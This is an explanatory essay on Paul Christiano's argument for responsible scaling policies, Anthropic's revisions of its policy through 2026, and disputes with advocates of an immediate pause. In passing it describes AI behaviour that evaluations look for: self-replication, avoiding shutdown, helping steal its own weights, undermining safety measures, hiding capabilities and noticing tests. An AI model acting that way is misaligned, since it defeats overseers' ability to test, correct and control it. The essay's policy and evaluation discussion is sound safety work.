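# Paul Christiano on responsible scaling policies and AI regulation

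## The October 2023 case for conditional commitments to pause

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. At OpenAI he led the language model alignment group, and he was a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that researches the theory of alignment, and launched a project to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. These details come from his biography at NIST, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), which the US standards agency posted when he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

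People who feared a catastrophe from AI were divided over whether to press companies to declare in advance when they would pause development, or to press for everybody to pause now. In October 2023 Christiano, who was still running ARC, backed the advance declarations in a short essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, while conceding a great deal to the other side. He had a stake in the answer because he had helped to design the idea and sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would in time choose most of that company's board, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reminded him late that year in the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*.

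### Where responsible scaling policies came from

In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), an AI developer states publicly which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. "Scaling" here means any increase in what AI systems can do, whether from a bigger training run or from better tools and prompts.

The idea grew out of testing at ARC Evals, ARC's evaluation project, which Beth Barnes ran with Christiano and the philanthropic strategist Holden Karnofsky as advisers. Her team wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running on a cloud server, earn money and use it to run more copies of itself. They put models in a loop where they could run code and control a browser, set them tasks such as installing an open-source language model on a server, and noted where they got stuck. Even the best public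 models failed at fairly basic steps. But such tests raise the question of what a company should do when a model passes. On its early website, ARC Evals raised the possibility of voluntary safety standards covering security, monitoring and alignment, though the team was not yet sure it would ever issue any.

By September 2023 the idea was called a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic was the first to adopt one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September and thanked Christiano and ARC Evals for the framework. A week later the ARC Evals team, which became the independent nonprofit METR that December, published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, and credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content. In a good policy, they wrote, the developer names the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections that currently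 limit the risk, and the tests that would give early warning. The developer also says whether it is prepared to pause if its protections become inadequate, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments.

The timing was awkward because many of the same people were already arguing about a pause. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, written during an "AI Pause Debate Week" on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI safety researchers often dispute strategy, Rob Bensinger (2023) agreed with another participant that the world needed a pause on large training runs. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing as evhub (2023), complained that pause advocacy had no coherent policy behind it. Readers of the ARC Evals post worried that people would treat companies' promises to stop later as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate pause.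 On 26 October, ARC Evals amended the post to prevent that reading and referred readers to Christiano's essay for his views.

### From unprepared developers to a published plan

Christiano wrote that developers lacked the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman AI systems without considerable risk, and the security and internal controls even to train such systems safely. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, anyone who copies its weights (the numbers that make up the model) has the model, even if the company never releases it, so a commitment that takes effect only at release would come too late.

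He therefore concluded, as any pause advocate might, that development would eventually have to pause unless protections improved. He added that in an ideal world, the safest course would be to pause immediately and wait until people were better prepared.

Christiano did not demand exactly that because he thought the risk from the models of 2023 was low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue, provided it had a good enough plan for detecting rising risk and reacting to it. He told Patel that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do real harm but posed little risk of catastrophe through either takeover or misuse. In replies under the essay, he called the risk small but non-negligible even below the capability level at which Anthropic had promised to tighten its protections, and said he would himself vote for stricter measures on any system bigger than LLaMA, which Meta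 had released that February.

One reader, who had helped draft the testing methods for Anthropic's policy, replied that carrying on might be "defensible" for an individual company or country but was not sensible for the world. The reader put the chance that better tools and extra training could overcome the key limitations of existing AI agents at perhaps one in a thousand, and would not have scaled up at all at those odds if they had been in charge of the whole world. I think the reader was addressing a different question more than disagreeing with Christiano.

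A company that stops alone gives up its place and may barely change the overall danger, which does fall if everyone stops together. Christiano had called it "defensible" for a company to continue, though he said in an aside that an ideal world would pause.

Whether a developer could continue therefore depended on its plan, and Christiano was strict about what counted as one. AI systems might keep improving quickly, so a vague promise to improve safety eventually was not enough. He wanted developers to name the threats that concerned them, the measurements that would show a threat had become real, and the action they would take in response. If a developer had said it would secure its weights and then found that it could not, it would pause until it could. The aim was for developers to avoid ever having to pause by strengthening their protections before their models' capabilities made them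 necessary.

Christiano saw a separate benefit in publishing the commitments, because outsiders cannot debate a private intention. Once one company has stated its precautions and its reasons for them, a critic can ask why a rival does not take those particular precautions, rather than complain generally that the rival seems reckless. He saw this as a first step towards regulation, which he thought necessary in any case.

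### One commitment, from trigger to restart

Biological weapons are the standard example, and *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works it out in the most detail. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) The trigger is a model that can coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagined someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. He suggested that a model would meet the trigger if it gave this person more than a 10 percent chance of success.

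Nobody can run that experiment directly, but researchers can approximate it by having volunteers do similarly difficult laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, some with the model's help and some without. More often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably safe in this respect. Good answers are only a reason to examine the model more closely.

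The warning also has to come early, because a model keeps gaining ability as it trains. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better techniques as well as more computing power, and also every three months. It aimed to set its tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering one test could then reach at most about two thirds of the dangerous level by the next. This reasoning holds only if the sixfold margin is real, and in 2023 nobody had much basis for measuring it.

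Suppose a model triggers the warning test while a criminal group could still steal its weights. Under Anthropic's procedure, the company stops training and staff check whether the warning was sound. If the test was too cautious, they write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model is close to the danger level, training stays stopped until the company has defined the next level of safeguards and put the required security in place. For this kind of risk, the security must make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and states able to do so only at significant expense. If the model has already passed the danger level, the company immediately locks down the weights and its executives consider deleting them.

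Meeting the security standard allows a developer to resume training but not to release the model. Before release, expert testers must spend at least many dozens of hours on each type of threat trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model with its safeguards on, and fail.

This sequence includes no dates. A pause over security might last as long as it takes to rebuild some computer systems. METR thought a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause if an AI could cause human extinction, or could speed the arrival of such an AI by automating AI research, because adequate protection could require advances in basic science that nobody can schedule.

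### How he ranked the pauses

Christiano thought a global, long-lasting and effectively enforced pause on frontier AI would reduce catastrophic risk more than the other options he discussed. The pause he described included a moratorium on developing and producing some kinds of computing hardware. Without one, chips accumulate during the pause, and developers can use them to move faster when it ends. This is usually called a hardware overhang.

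Christiano was much less sure about pausing large training runs only in the West while leaving chip production untouched. He thought this would invite a burst of catch-up growth and drive AI development into countries with laxer rules. He called its effect on catastrophic risk "more ambiguous".

Christiano partly explained his reasoning in his interview with Patel. He guessed that if developers slowed down by a year now, they would later make up half or perhaps two thirds of that year by making the easy improvements faster, leaving a net gain of four to six months. Time might also be more useful later, when people would know more and be readier to act. For these reasons, he had thought a slowdown less worthwhile two years earlier. By late 2023 he judged a pause good on balance, since governments and researchers were now doing enough to make use of the time. But he thought a pause would do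 more harm than good if companies kept making chips and building data centres throughout. He doubted that they would, because Nvidia, the main supplier, depends on demand from AI developers. That doubt weakens his objection about hardware but not his objection about laxer countries.

Karnofsky, who had promoted RSPs alongside him, was warmer towards a national halt. In *We're not ready* (2023) he wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him. He thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress on training runs larger than the current best would probably be good, even with weak enforcement and no limits on hardware, because of the signal it would send abroad. He thought it would be bad to have a pause by executive order that was spottily enforced and likely to lapse with the next change of party. He held both opinions with low confidence. The comparison suggests that the dispute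 over partial pauses was at least as much about politics as about chips, because the two sides had to judge whether a first, leaky halt would lead to a tighter one or discredit the idea.

Christiano thought a global pause would be safer than conditional pauses, but he considered conditional pauses the better goal to work for. He thought good RSPs could secure most of the benefit, with perhaps a tenfold cut in risk, an estimate that readers challenged at once. He did not want a global pause to be the only option because it would be politically and practically difficult, would have major downsides, and seemed unlikely to happen without much clearer evidence of serious risk. The world was not united around preventing catastrophe, but people who disagree about the danger can still agree that a developer should stop if its model proves able to help build a bioweapon, even if those who think the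 danger remote expect this commitment to require little of developers and those who think it close expect it to halt the industry.

He gave a further reason more plainly in his replies than in the essay. He did not know whether even a conditional pause would be feasible once the evidence arrived, but he thought it would be much more feasible if good safety standards were already in place and tests had found dangerous capabilities. On this view, RSPs help produce the evidence and habits that a larger pause would need. Besides company promises, the version he credited with the large reduction in risk included international coordination to regulate AI, and he allowed for export controls on countries that stayed out. That goes beyond the policy Anthropic had published in September, so he was not comparing a global treaty with a voluntary policy.

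### What the argument takes for granted

On this reasoning, continuing development is defensible only if warning signs appear before a catastrophe. Christiano expected that stronger signs of dangerous capabilities would probably come first. Bioweapons fit that expectation because people already know what the harm looks like and can search for the steps towards it. But he conceded to Patel that AI systems would eventually enable entirely different ways of killing people that no list drawn up in 2023 would contain. When a reader objected that a danger nobody had thought of could strike before any company stopped, he accepted the worry as valid. He denied, however, that anyone could shift the burden of proof just by declaring it shifted, since governments and developers would need to be persuaded.

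Tests must then detect the warning signs. Christiano asked for consistent standards that return "unsafe" in more than 90 percent of the cases where a system is unsafe. METR admitted that it could not be sure of building tests that would catch the warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. Testing gets harder as models become more capable, because a model that understands its situation may notice that it is being tested. Anthropic warned in its policy that a misaligned model at a later level might conceal its capabilities.

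Finally, the developer has to be able and willing to stop. Christiano saw the trouble here, writing in his replies that he was primarily worried about implementation and much less about failures that would arrive undetected. He thought almost all of the risk came from people failing to manage dangers that were already apparent. Anthropic promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. Yet METR's own advice allowed a developer to keep scaling, in some scenarios, if it judged its rivals' work unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of stopping them, so long as it told its board, its employees and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Christiano also told Patel that larger compromises might be worth making if enough unsafe development was under way.

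## Anthropic's policy and what Christiano wanted from law

Christiano published his essay about five weeks after Anthropic released its policy, which he used as his worked example. He called the policy "a significant step in the right direction" but said there was still a long way to go, and he listed four features he valued and four he hoped would improve. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times.

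### What Christiano saw in the 2023 version

Anthropic sorted its precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running.

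Christiano liked that specific test results would move Anthropic to ASL-3. He thought the threshold was more than 90 percent likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. The tests for autonomy were the most specific. Anthropic listed five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that carries a language model between machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing at least half the tasks triggered ASL-3. Anthropic had nothing as definite for biological weapons and was still working out with outside experts which attacks to worry about.

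He also valued the stated security goal for ASL-3, which was meant to stop criminals but not a determined state. Outsiders can dispute whether that goal is high enough and whether the company has reached it.

Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but it promised to publish a definition and a set of tests, with its board's approval, before scaling past ASL-3. Without such a promise, a company could train a model that reached a level for which it had no rules. Anthropic's early guess was that ASL-4 might cover models able to replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, or models whose weights would greatly boost a malicious AI project. It also guessed that security would have to make theft of the model prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from some of Anthropic's employees and from the model itself, and that the company would need positive evidence that the model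 would not try to undermine its safety measures. Christiano expected this security to be extremely difficult to achieve and thought the evidence would require new science.

Christiano thought the policy's evaluations were concrete but "extremely rough and preliminary", and he wanted a clearer link between test results and actual risk. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out the audits and mock attacks that would give outsiders confidence in Anthropic's security. To change the policy, Anthropic had to get its board's approval, consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which Christiano sat, and publish the new text. He still wanted effective independent oversight. He also found ASL-4 too vague. If Anthropic could not yet say more about it, he wanted a clearer process for deciding whether a set of protections was adequate.

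### What happened to the promise to stop

Anthropic at first emphasized its willingness to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. When it announced the policy, it argued that the prospect of a pause would push it to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow it to scale further. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

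Anthropic changed the policy's tests before it changed the promise. In October 2024, according to the policy's changelog, the company replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. Early signs of self-replication now prompted further study instead of triggering ASL-3, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first specified did not need such strong protections. Christiano and ARC Evals had advised on the original tests.

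Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully followed its rules in the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then dropped the fixed margin, saying the science was not mature enough to support a precise number.

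The case for these changes is reasonable, since a fixed test can miss a new danger or raise a false alarm. But an outsider can check whether a model passed three out of five tasks much more easily than whether a company's safety argument is good enough.

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it reached the level below, saying that dangerous abilities do not fall into clear levels. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. It activated ASL-3 protections the same month. At that point Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

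The company gave up that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 (version 3.0). Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections planned for later levels. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

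Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry.

In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections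 are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, which people who worry about AI competition see as the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he credited it with openly admitting this. In reply to the general complaint, the employee who led the rewrite said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause, and the 2023 text supports that description. A company can reserve the right to amend a promise without making the promise depend on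 its competitors, and the 2023 emergency exception was far too narrow to cover an ordinary commercial race.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Progress would double only if effective compute grew 81-fold in one year, which normally takes two.

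In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a filing to investors, dated 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think this model had met the threshold on its own, but was uncertain.

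Under the 2023 guess at ASL-4, a model that greatly accelerated AI research could have required security that could withstand state attackers, and a positive case for safety, before training continued. Under the current policy, reaching the threshold can oblige Anthropic to obtain an outside review and makes the two promises about competitors relevant, but it does not by itself stop anything.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the company's recent steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said the company would stop if it no longer believed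 it could build AI safely.

The unconditional commitment Anthropic made in 2023 was therefore no longer in place, although the company was still willing to delay a product. Pausing general release also does less than the pause Christiano had in mind, because the weights can still be stolen.

### How his four complaints fared

Anthropic has done the most on outside scrutiny. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, how it protects them and why it thinks the remaining risk is justified. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that matters, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete text and publish an assessment. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the choice of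 reviewers. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company has followed its own procedures.

This partly meets Christiano's complaint about audits. However, he had asked specifically about security, and having an expert read a security report is different from having one try to break in. METR's review covered automated research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether it mattered to the findings.

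Anthropic has not addressed Christiano's complaint about who approves changes. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, much as in 2023. The board and the trust must now both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway. This is a real check on individual decisions, but it gives nobody outside the company a veto over the rules.

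Anthropic says its evaluations remain inadequate. The company has run many more of them since 2023, but the science is still not good enough to show conclusively whether a model near a threshold has crossed it.

Anthropic no longer defines future levels such as ASL-4 by lists of required protections. It now describes the dangerous ability in some detail and asks what a developer would have to show to justify continuing. Christiano had said that a clearer decision process would do if a clearer definition was impossible, and the Risk Reports partly provide one. But the chief executive and the responsible officer usually make the final judgement, so he got more of a procedure than an independent decision.

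### Why he wanted governments to go further

Christiano did not present company policies as a substitute for regulation. He expected that some developers would not adopt them and that those that did would lack adequate oversight. He thought the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to provide voluntarily, even if every company adopted a policy.

His estimate that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold helps explain this, because a tenfold cut in a large risk can still leave a lot of risk. He thought people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1 percent risk of extinction. He accepted that someone more pessimistic might expect a 10 percent risk of global catastrophe even if every developer had a very good policy. He thought the danger, including some chance of a catastrophe surprisingly soon, was already large enough in 2023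 for a sufficiently competent state to regulate immediately.

He suggested that governments could require additional protections before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones. Some of those protections, such as much better security or risk evaluations, might take a long time, so the rule would often cause a temporary pause. Governments could also limit how fast the effective compute of the leading models grew. He gave no figure, but at the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a limit of threefold a year would spread one year's growth over two. Slower growth would give society more time to adapt and make each new model less likely to surprise its developers. He wanted countries to coordinate eventually.

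Both domestic measures would apply whether or not a model had failed a test, so they would have avoided the problem Anthropic later had when it could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. A limit on effective compute would have its own measurement problem, because regulators can count chips but would probably need the developer's data to work out how much its training methods had improved.

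### Whether company policies led to law

Christiano predicted that RSPs would make regulation easier. Companies would develop procedures and experience that legislators could draw on, and their example would make serious precautions seem legitimate. He said he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had believed the opposite. He added that he was not a policy expert, but that people who knew more about policy seemed broadly to agree with him.

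According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have since started to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. This requirement is close to the basic form of an RSP. Anthropic doesn't mention a duty to pause under any of these rules, but its description is too short to show whether some provision could force a developer to stop. How much such a law restrains a developer depends on what the framework must contain and whether anyone can reject it.

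Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped inform these rules. This is plausible because the rules resemble those policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, so legislators had several examples to work from. But Anthropic is judging its own influence, and governments might have required published safety plans anyway. Critics who see RSPs as a route to regulatory capture would likewise need to show that legislators would otherwise have passed something stronger.

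Anthropic is more persuasive where it admits failure. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Christiano had similarly expected dangerous test results to make a pause more feasible. Instead the results were ambiguous, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported that safety had yet to have much influence on federal policy. RSPs probably gave legislators a model for disclosure rules, but they did not produce the clear warning that was supposed to lead to stricter rules.

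Christiano thought the public should demand more than companies volunteer, and the laws also seem to fall short of that. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding safety goals on which it grades itself, and says this gives the public much more detail than existing legislation requires. In November 2026 Amodei was still proposing legislation that would require testing and auditing and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. The speed limits resemble the cap on compute growth that Christiano had suggested three years earlier.

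## The dispute with advocates of an immediate pause

Christiano had already conceded that a well-enforced global pause would be safer than conditional commitments. He and his critics disagreed about how much RSPs would reduce the risk, what tests could prove, and whether pausing later would be any easier than pausing now, which are mostly factual questions. Although they agreed about the danger, they also had political disagreements about what to tell governments and whether a weak first step would lead to stronger law or take its place.

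### How much risk a very good policy would remove

One reader of Christiano's essay called the tenfold estimate "wild". The reader thought the outcome depended largely on how hard alignment turned out to be. If alignment was easy, ordinary effort would be enough, and if it was very hard, a pause of a few years would not save anyone. RSPs would make the difference only if the difficulty fell somewhere in between.

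The reader at first thought very good RSPs would cut the risk by a factor of about 1.15. Another participant objected that regulation can have very large effects, as in nuclear power, medicines and workplace safety. The participant cited Wikipedia figures according to which fatal accidents at work are about 17 times rarer in the Netherlands than in the United States. The reader accepted the point and raised the estimate to about 1.25.

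Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 10 percent. Christiano's factor of ten would reduce it to 1 percent, and the reader's revised factor to 8 percent.

Christiano and the reader disagreed partly because they meant different things by "very good". The reader meant a policy better than about 95 percent of those anyone could realistically hope for, while Christiano meant very good implementation backed by international regulation. He admitted that he was probably assuming the kind of political will a global moratorium would need, though he thought his version could work with significantly less. Under these assumptions, the tenfold figure reflected his estimate of the chance that strong evidence of danger would arrive before a catastrophe.

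Even so, they disagreed about what a long pause would achieve. Christiano expected good policies to force a much longer halt if alignment proved extremely difficult. He thought that in a world that had stopped a $10 trillion industry for years, the most serious safety effort might be a thousand times larger than a minimal one. If that still failed, he saw perhaps a 50 percent chance of holding off AI for many years, until other technologies or better institutions changed the situation. The reader guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove only about 5 percent of the risk, and later raised this to 20 percent. Neither had data on how hard alignment is likely to be, and the reader asked whether anyone else did.

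In March 2026 the reader withdrew a related forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk from about 60 percent to about 50 percent. The reader's note included no new number, so it does not show that the reader had accepted Christiano's estimate.

Another reader pointed out that Christiano's tenfold cut in risk could not apply to every way the future might go badly, whatever one assumes about alignment. Christiano had elsewhere put a 15 percent probability on humanity going wrong in some other way during rapid technological change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia, and he agreed that an RSP would not address this. If that 15 percent stays fixed, a tenfold cut in the total would require a starting risk of at least 150 percent, which is impossible. He thought a pause could help with these other dangers mainly by slowing technology down in general, and he doubted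 that people were getting better prepared for them at any appreciable rate.

### What tests can prove

Hubinger, writing as evhub, gave the fullest account of how testing might lead to a real halt. He worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He distinguished capability evaluations from what he called safety evaluations, which test whether a model would try to do something dangerous. He thought researchers could already do capability evaluations reliably but did not yet know how to do safety evaluations.

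In Christiano's plan, companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach stated capabilities, and governments then turn the promises into law. Meanwhile, researchers learn to understand models' internals well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions. If they can't do this by the time a model might be capable of taking over, scaling stays blocked.

This was why he called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. Someone who wants a permanent stop could ask for conditions that are practically impossible to meet.

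David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected under Evan Hubinger's post that capability tests were not reliable either. People keep finding new ways to draw abilities out of a model after testing has finished, and a model built into a larger system can do things it cannot do alone. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put his claim too strongly, but he thought such improvements were small compared with the gains from scaling. He said that getting a model to reason step by step did little for most tasks, an example that now looks weak because developers train their leading models to reason at length. His better reply was that a company could keep its strongest model in-house, or share it only with partners whose software it could test directly. This would limit what outside users could discover, but it would not help if somebody stole the weights.

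Joe Collman wanted a much higher standard. In a comment on Evan Hubinger's post, he called for a pause until developers could provide strong evidence that no unforeseen catastrophic problem remained. Hubinger shared the worry and said it was why he wanted tests of understanding. But he did not want to define those tests yet, because he thought any measure of understanding written in 2023 would be easy to game. Collman thought that waiting to see what was achievable would produce requirements chosen so that scaling could continue.

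Siméon Campos, who had been working on AI standards with European and international bodies, compared RSPs with risk management in other dangerous industries. An organisation normally first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then searches systematically for risks, estimates each one, and makes changes until the remaining risk is within the limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor design to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. An RSP instead starts with particular capabilities and sets no limit on the probability of disaster. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world, and Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

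Campos informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew on the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given how poorly people could measure capabilities. Several answers were above 1 percent, and the highest was 5 percent. These estimates are still hard to check, because even at a risk of 5 percent a year, the world would have about a 93 percent chance of surviving the 18 months since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections.

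Campos knew that such estimates were difficult. He wrote that engineers can bound the risk from a reactor because they understand reactors, while nobody understands a large language model nearly as well. He concluded that a developer that cannot show the risk is acceptable has failed, whereas Christiano expected developers and governments to need persuading before they would stop. The two would have disagreed about the burden of proof even if they had agreed on every probability.

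### Whether a later pause would be easier

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the hardware overhang argument, writing that training bigger models attracts the investment that pays for more chips, so a halt in training would slow chip production too. The critic added that AI Impacts, a research group, had found no historical case of such an overhang. Christiano had partly granted the economic point in his remarks to Patel about Nvidia. The lack of precedents is weaker evidence, because there have been few pauses of this kind to examine.

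Other participants noticed that the overhang argument applied equally to RSPs. Chips would pile up during a conditional pause as they would during an immediate one, and the conditional pause would start later, with more chips already installed. One participant argued that to prefer RSPs consistently, a person would have to believe that safety researchers would make more progress with more advanced models, and that existing protections were good enough to build the next generation at low risk. Together, these beliefs could give someone a reason to wait that didn't depend on overhang. But anyone who rejected either belief and opposed an immediate pause because of overhang ought to be sceptical of RSPs too.

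Pause advocates tended to reject the second belief. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hubinger claimed that nobody liked this proposal. A commenter on his post replied that they were very willing to defend it. The commenter agreed that the next generation of models was unlikely to threaten human survival, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power. The commenter wrote that a 1 percent risk to eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, among people who had no idea that anyone was taking the risk.

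### The name and the message to governments

Besides accepting the complaint about a 1 percent risk of extinction, Christiano wrote that "responsible scaling policy" might not be the right term. He saw some good in a company publicly claiming to be responsible, because critics could then attack the claim. But he thought it would be bad if the word "responsible" gave people a false sense of security, or seemed intended to.

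Collman objected more to "scaling". He pointed out that the phrase "responsible fishing policy" implies that the fishing will continue, and suggested "responsible training and deployment policy" instead. Campos preferred "voluntary safety commitments". Anthropic has kept the original name.

The name "responsible scaling policy" mattered because critics expected officials to read little else. One commenter accused RSP supporters of a motte-and-bailey, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a more defensible one under attack. The commenter thought a good RSP would name the tests, the scores that would halt training and the safeguards that would follow, with reasons to expect those safeguards to work. Anthropic's policy mostly promised to work these things out later. The commenter feared that policymakers would hear about the detailed kind of policy and approve one like Anthropic's.

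A participant called Zach replied that Anthropic had not been reckless, since writing the ideal policy was an unsolved problem and nobody else could have written much better commitments. The commenter answered that if nobody could write a good enough policy, governments needed to hear that, and to hear that the world might have to pause for decades. The commenter also thought that a week or two of work would produce stronger commitments, though perhaps not ones Anthropic would agree to.

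ARC Evals had worsened the dispute by presenting RSPs as a possible "middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. Amodei went further in a podcast that October, calling an indefinite or fixed-term pause an "extreme position" that did not make much sense to him. Campos wanted every RSP to state that it was not a public policy recommendation and to link to a document describing measures that would be sufficient.

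The fear of a misleading impression proved justified, at least about Anthropic. A commenter replying to Karnofsky recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had described the RSP as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February 2026, Karnofsky regretted that people had come to treat the original as a "sacred cow" and wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

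### Whether to say that a pause would be safer

Some critics wanted RSP supporters to make a small concession by saying prominently that a good global pause would reduce the risk further, as Christiano had said in the middle of his essay. One reader said this needed to be "shouted from the rooftops" because the public would otherwise take "responsible scaling" to mean that pushing ahead was as safe as possible. In that reader's view, developers were running huge risks because politicians had failed to coordinate.

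Hubinger disagreed, although he accepted that a sufficiently good pause would work. He wanted people to be loud about the danger, but thought that demanding support for the most extreme remedy had hurt other causes. He compared such a demand to requiring climate scientists to call for the end of capitalism because ending it would, in theory, solve climate change.

A critic answered that saying a policy would solve the problem is different from endorsing it. Someone can say in two sentences that a global pause would be best and that another measure is more likely to be adopted. Another participant doubted that the public would follow even that much nuance. The critic then asked only that every detailed policy document include the statement, so that everyone with real influence would know that the only doubt about a global pause was whether anyone could achieve it in the right form.

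The critic also distinguished two reasons people decline to support a pause. Some think it would be excellent but will never happen, while others think governments would carry it out badly and do harm. According to the critic, the campaign group PauseAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected only to people staying silent for the first reason.

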